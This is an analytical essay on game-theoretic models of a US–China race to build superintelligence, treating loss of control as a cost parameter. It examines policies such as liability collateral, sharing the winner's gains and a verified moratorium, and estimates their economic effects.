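- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states suffer it.
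- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The higher it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a state's chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that pauses and wins has none. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are uncertain. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes this bad.

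Their formulas give the following payoffs for two evenly matched states when the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| What a state does | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and its rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races while its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races, and its rival races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

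When C is below 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do the same as the other, which they call trust. Above 8.9, pausing is better even against a racing rival, which they call safe harmony.

The fourth outcome, subversion, appears when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leading state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Its lead is large enough that it can pause, but its rival can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the rival races. A government that is well ahead therefore can't assume that its rival will pause too.

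The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions, as the formulas show for evenly matched states.

| Assumption | Both can keep pausing if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of a safe win (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing brings a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
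| Racing brings a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the last two rows, a more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier to keep but a lone pause much harder. This is because the model ties speed to risk, so a state that accepts a 30 percent risk also gets much further ahead of a cautious rival.

"Pausing" in the formulas is also milder than a moratorium, because if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. Suppose instead that a moratorium meant nobody built it, and that each state valued the present situation at 0.5. A state that raced alone would then be certain to win, and C would have to be at least 2.3, rather than 1.6, for both to keep pausing.

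Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the government safety institutes that followed. Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and some of the evidence comes from the institute's own letter and polling. This is a reason for caution about the trend, though not about the formulas, which anyone can check. Most of the government actions also date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues, who share a co-author with the moratorium paper, write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

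### A problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival might then go to war to stop another state from getting it. An AI that could defeat a superpower would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it could overthrow the government at home. Because the power that makes winning attractive also makes the race very dangerous, they conclude that both states should prefer that nobody race, which is similar to the trust outcome.

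The paper illustrates this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, contradicting its text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. In the example from RAND's game, the threshold was 53 percent.

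Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But their result depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to see a 50 percent chance that its rival was holding back before it did the same.

In another of their examples, the United States decides to build superintelligence even though it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even if neither country became less afraid of losing control.

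### Would the rival deploy anyway?

In Tan's game, the follower's payoff is calculated as if the rival deploys immediately with an equally safe system, so waiting changes who causes the catastrophe but not how likely it is. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a cautious state might still win, and then there is no catastrophe. If two evenly matched states both race, the risk is 15 percent. If one pauses, the other wins 82 percent of the time, and the risk falls to about 12 percent. That small reduction is worth a lot if C is large enough.

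Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons points to the same assumption. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, because its rival probably won't launch one either. Tan's formula for when a first strike is worthwhile is the same as the one for when deploying AGI benefits the leader, except that it includes D. The danger cancels out in the AGI game because a state that waits is still exposed to it, not just because both countries would suffer.

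Tan's formula can be extended to a rival that might not deploy. Let q be the chance that it deploys if this state waits, and suppose that otherwise nothing happens. The state then deploys if V is greater than

(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π

With the same cost and chance of safety as before, the thresholds are as follows.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway, q | Threshold if D is $20 trillion ($ trillion) | Threshold if D is $100 trillion ($ trillion) |
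|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| 0% | 6.25 | 26.25 |

A 10 percent chance that the rival will wait is enough to make a state's decision depend on D, the size of the catastrophe. With an AGI worth $3 trillion, a state that is 90 percent sure its rival will deploy also deploys if D is $20 trillion, but waits if D is $100 trillion. Tan's result that D doesn't matter is exact only when q, the probability that the rival deploys, is 100 percent.

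Waiting can also make the world safer if the rival isn't ready yet. Tan assumes that AGI gets safer as researchers spend more time on it. A rival that needs another year to finish would use that year for safety research too, and its system might carry a 13 percent risk instead of 20 percent. The D terms would no longer cancel.

The moratorium model has the opposite weakness, because it assumes the race ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might continue and build its own superintelligence. If the cautious winner couldn't prevent that, its caution would only have postponed the danger, and the result would be closer to Tan's.

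Tan attributes the difference from RAND's result to timing. In RAND's model, countries choose whether to start a race, while in Tan's they already face a rival that is speeding up. His model probably best describes the last weeks before deployment, when both sides have a working system and neither can rely on the other to hold back.

There is little evidence that the two countries have reached that point. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. According to the moratorium paper, however, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Alibaba's plan to spend more than $53 billion on a route to superintelligence as a sign that China wouldn't stop. That sum is only about 7 percent of what four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

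Tan's model may fit companies better than states. An AI developer that delays a product can be fairly sure that one of its competitors won't. But companies, unlike states, have a government above them that can make them all wait.

A rise in perceived danger has so far had little effect on the US and Chinese governments. In September 2026, after a series of incidents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on both countries to slow down. Trump and Xi seemed uninterested, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes it as a channel for discussing AI safety, which is much less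 than an agreement to slow down. Tan would have predicted that the race would continue, but the moratorium model also predicts this if C is still too low or the two sides don't trust each other.

### Making the leader pay

The papers behind these models propose policies but don't estimate their economic effects. The effects described from here on are inferences, and the figures are illustrations.

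Tan first proposes charging only the leader for an unsafe deployment, because a cost that falls on one side doesn't cancel out. Before deploying, the leader would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified event occurs. The leader would lose this collateral if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A liability of D would be enough to close the gap between the first two thresholds, but Tan recommends 2D so that the leader also takes account of the other country's losses.

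The figure of 2D comes from an equation in which the leader loses the collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. But under Tan's design, the leader would lose it for any uncertified deployment, and a certain loss deters more than a possible one. On that reading, the collateral could be 2(1 − π)D, which is $8 trillion in the earlier example instead of $40 trillion, but still about a quarter of American GDP. Tan accepts that nobody could post 2D for a global catastrophe, and sees the rule as a practical target mainly for disasters that people would survive. A smaller amount would still delay deployment somewhat.

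Financial markets can't yet help much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that nobody has created such bonds for AI, because there is no accepted trigger for a payout. An AI provider's outage, for example, may be a poor measure of how much its customers have lost. An uncertified deployment would be easier to identify, but both countries would have to accept the same certificate.

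A national regulator could enforce the collateral requirement against companies, but it would be hard to enforce against a state, which might refuse to post the money or accept losing it. Tan admits that forfeiting the collateral could be a rational price for dominating the world. If the United States alone had such a rule, American companies would wait longer and China would have a better chance of going first. The two governments could deposit foreign bonds in a neutral country, but that would require a treaty.

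For a survivable disaster costing each country $250 billion, the collateral would be $500 billion. If a developer borrowed that at 6 percent and earned 4 percent on the safe bonds in the account, it would pay a net $10 billion a year. Large technology companies could afford this, but most start-ups couldn't. Investment would shift towards safety testing and systems that don't need a certificate, and shares in the leading developers would probably fall. Because the collateral would sit in safe assets, the government might borrow slightly more cheaply.

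The greater risk to public budgets comes from disasters that no insurer will cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. For a 1 percent yearly chance of a $250 billion loss, a fair premium would be $2.5 billion a year. Charging less would subsidise the race. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that developers insure each other instead, which would keep more of the cost off the public budget and give each developer a reason to watch the others.

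### Sharing the winner's gains

Tan also proposes giving the follower a share, S, of the prize. The first threshold then becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). At a share of 50 percent, neither state gains by going first. In the earlier example, a share of 44 percent would be enough to delay deployment until the two countries together stood to gain from it. The idea builds on the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits.

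Both models support sharing. In the moratorium model, it lowers the winner's advantage, W, which makes it easier for both states to pause. Sharing would therefore be useful whether or not the rival is likely to deploy anyway.

An agreement for the winner to compensate the loser would be hard to enforce, because the winner has to pay after it has won. If AGI brings a decisive military advantage, the loser will have no way to collect. Without such an advantage the loser could collect, but the two countries would also have had less reason to race. A military advantage also can't be divided the way profits can. The countries could exchange large stakes in each other's AI companies beforehand, so that payment didn't depend on the winner's goodwill, but both governments now restrict such investments for security reasons.

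Sharing the prize would reduce spending on the race because less would depend on who won. In Tullock's contest between two states for a prize of $400 billion, each spends $100 billion. If the loser is guaranteed 25 percent of the prize, winning is worth only $200 billion more than losing, and each state spends $50 billion. Chipmakers and builders would lose orders, but the states would keep more of the prize after their spending. The gap in share prices between leading and lagging AI developers would also narrow.

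The policy could be very expensive for the winner's treasury. If AGI earned $1 trillion a year in the United States, a 44 percent share would send $440 billion a year to China, about half of what the United States spends on defence. Congress seems unlikely to agree to that. A 25 percent share would cost $250 billion a year and, in the example, would only raise Tan's first threshold from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

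### A verified moratorium

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He thinks verification would help while both countries were clearly far from AGI, but could cause a sprint near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore proposes combining verification with a share of the gains. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful and argue that the threat of war could be enough enforcement. Wagman (2026) takes a middle position in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She thinks a pact could work without trust if it had agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes.

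Under a moratorium, each government would have to police its own companies. In September 2026, American lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would bind the United States but not China. If either country cheated, the main penalty would be that the other also resumed work. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let more people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, so a moratorium might only buy time.

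The economic cost would depend on what the treaty banned. A ban on training more powerful models would leave most existing data centres free to serve customers. If it removed a quarter of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026, and 70 percent of the cut was in the United States, American investment would fall by about $128 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP. GDP itself would fall by less because much of the equipment is imported. Memory would become cheaper, and if AI's effect on core inflation also shrank by a quarter, inflation would be about 0.1 percentage points lower.

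Share prices on 14 September 2026 give a hint of who would gain and lose from a slowdown. That was the first trading day after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, which OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. Nvidia fell by 3.3 percent, its competitor AMD by 4 percent, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk by about 5 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) explains that investors were beginning to separate companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. A truce in Tullock's contest would likewise let the contestants keep their money, while their suppliers would lose orders.

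The evidence from one day is weak. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5 percent, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists other causes, including higher oil prices, rising bond yields and an expected interest rate increase. Investors may also have doubted that any slowdown would happen. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make one unlikely. A binding treaty could therefore move prices much more. A large fall in AI shares would also reduce what their owners spend.

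Inspections would cost governments little compared with the growth they might give up. If more powerful models would have added 0.5 percent to GDP each year, a two-year moratorium would leave American GDP about 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. At 18 cents of tax per dollar of GDP, the government would lose about $58 billion a year until the economy caught up. This estimate may be too high, because businesses have yet to make full use of existing models. If less borrowing by AI companies lowered the interest rate on the federal debt by 0.1 percentage points, the government would eventually save $32 billion a year, more than half of the lost revenue.
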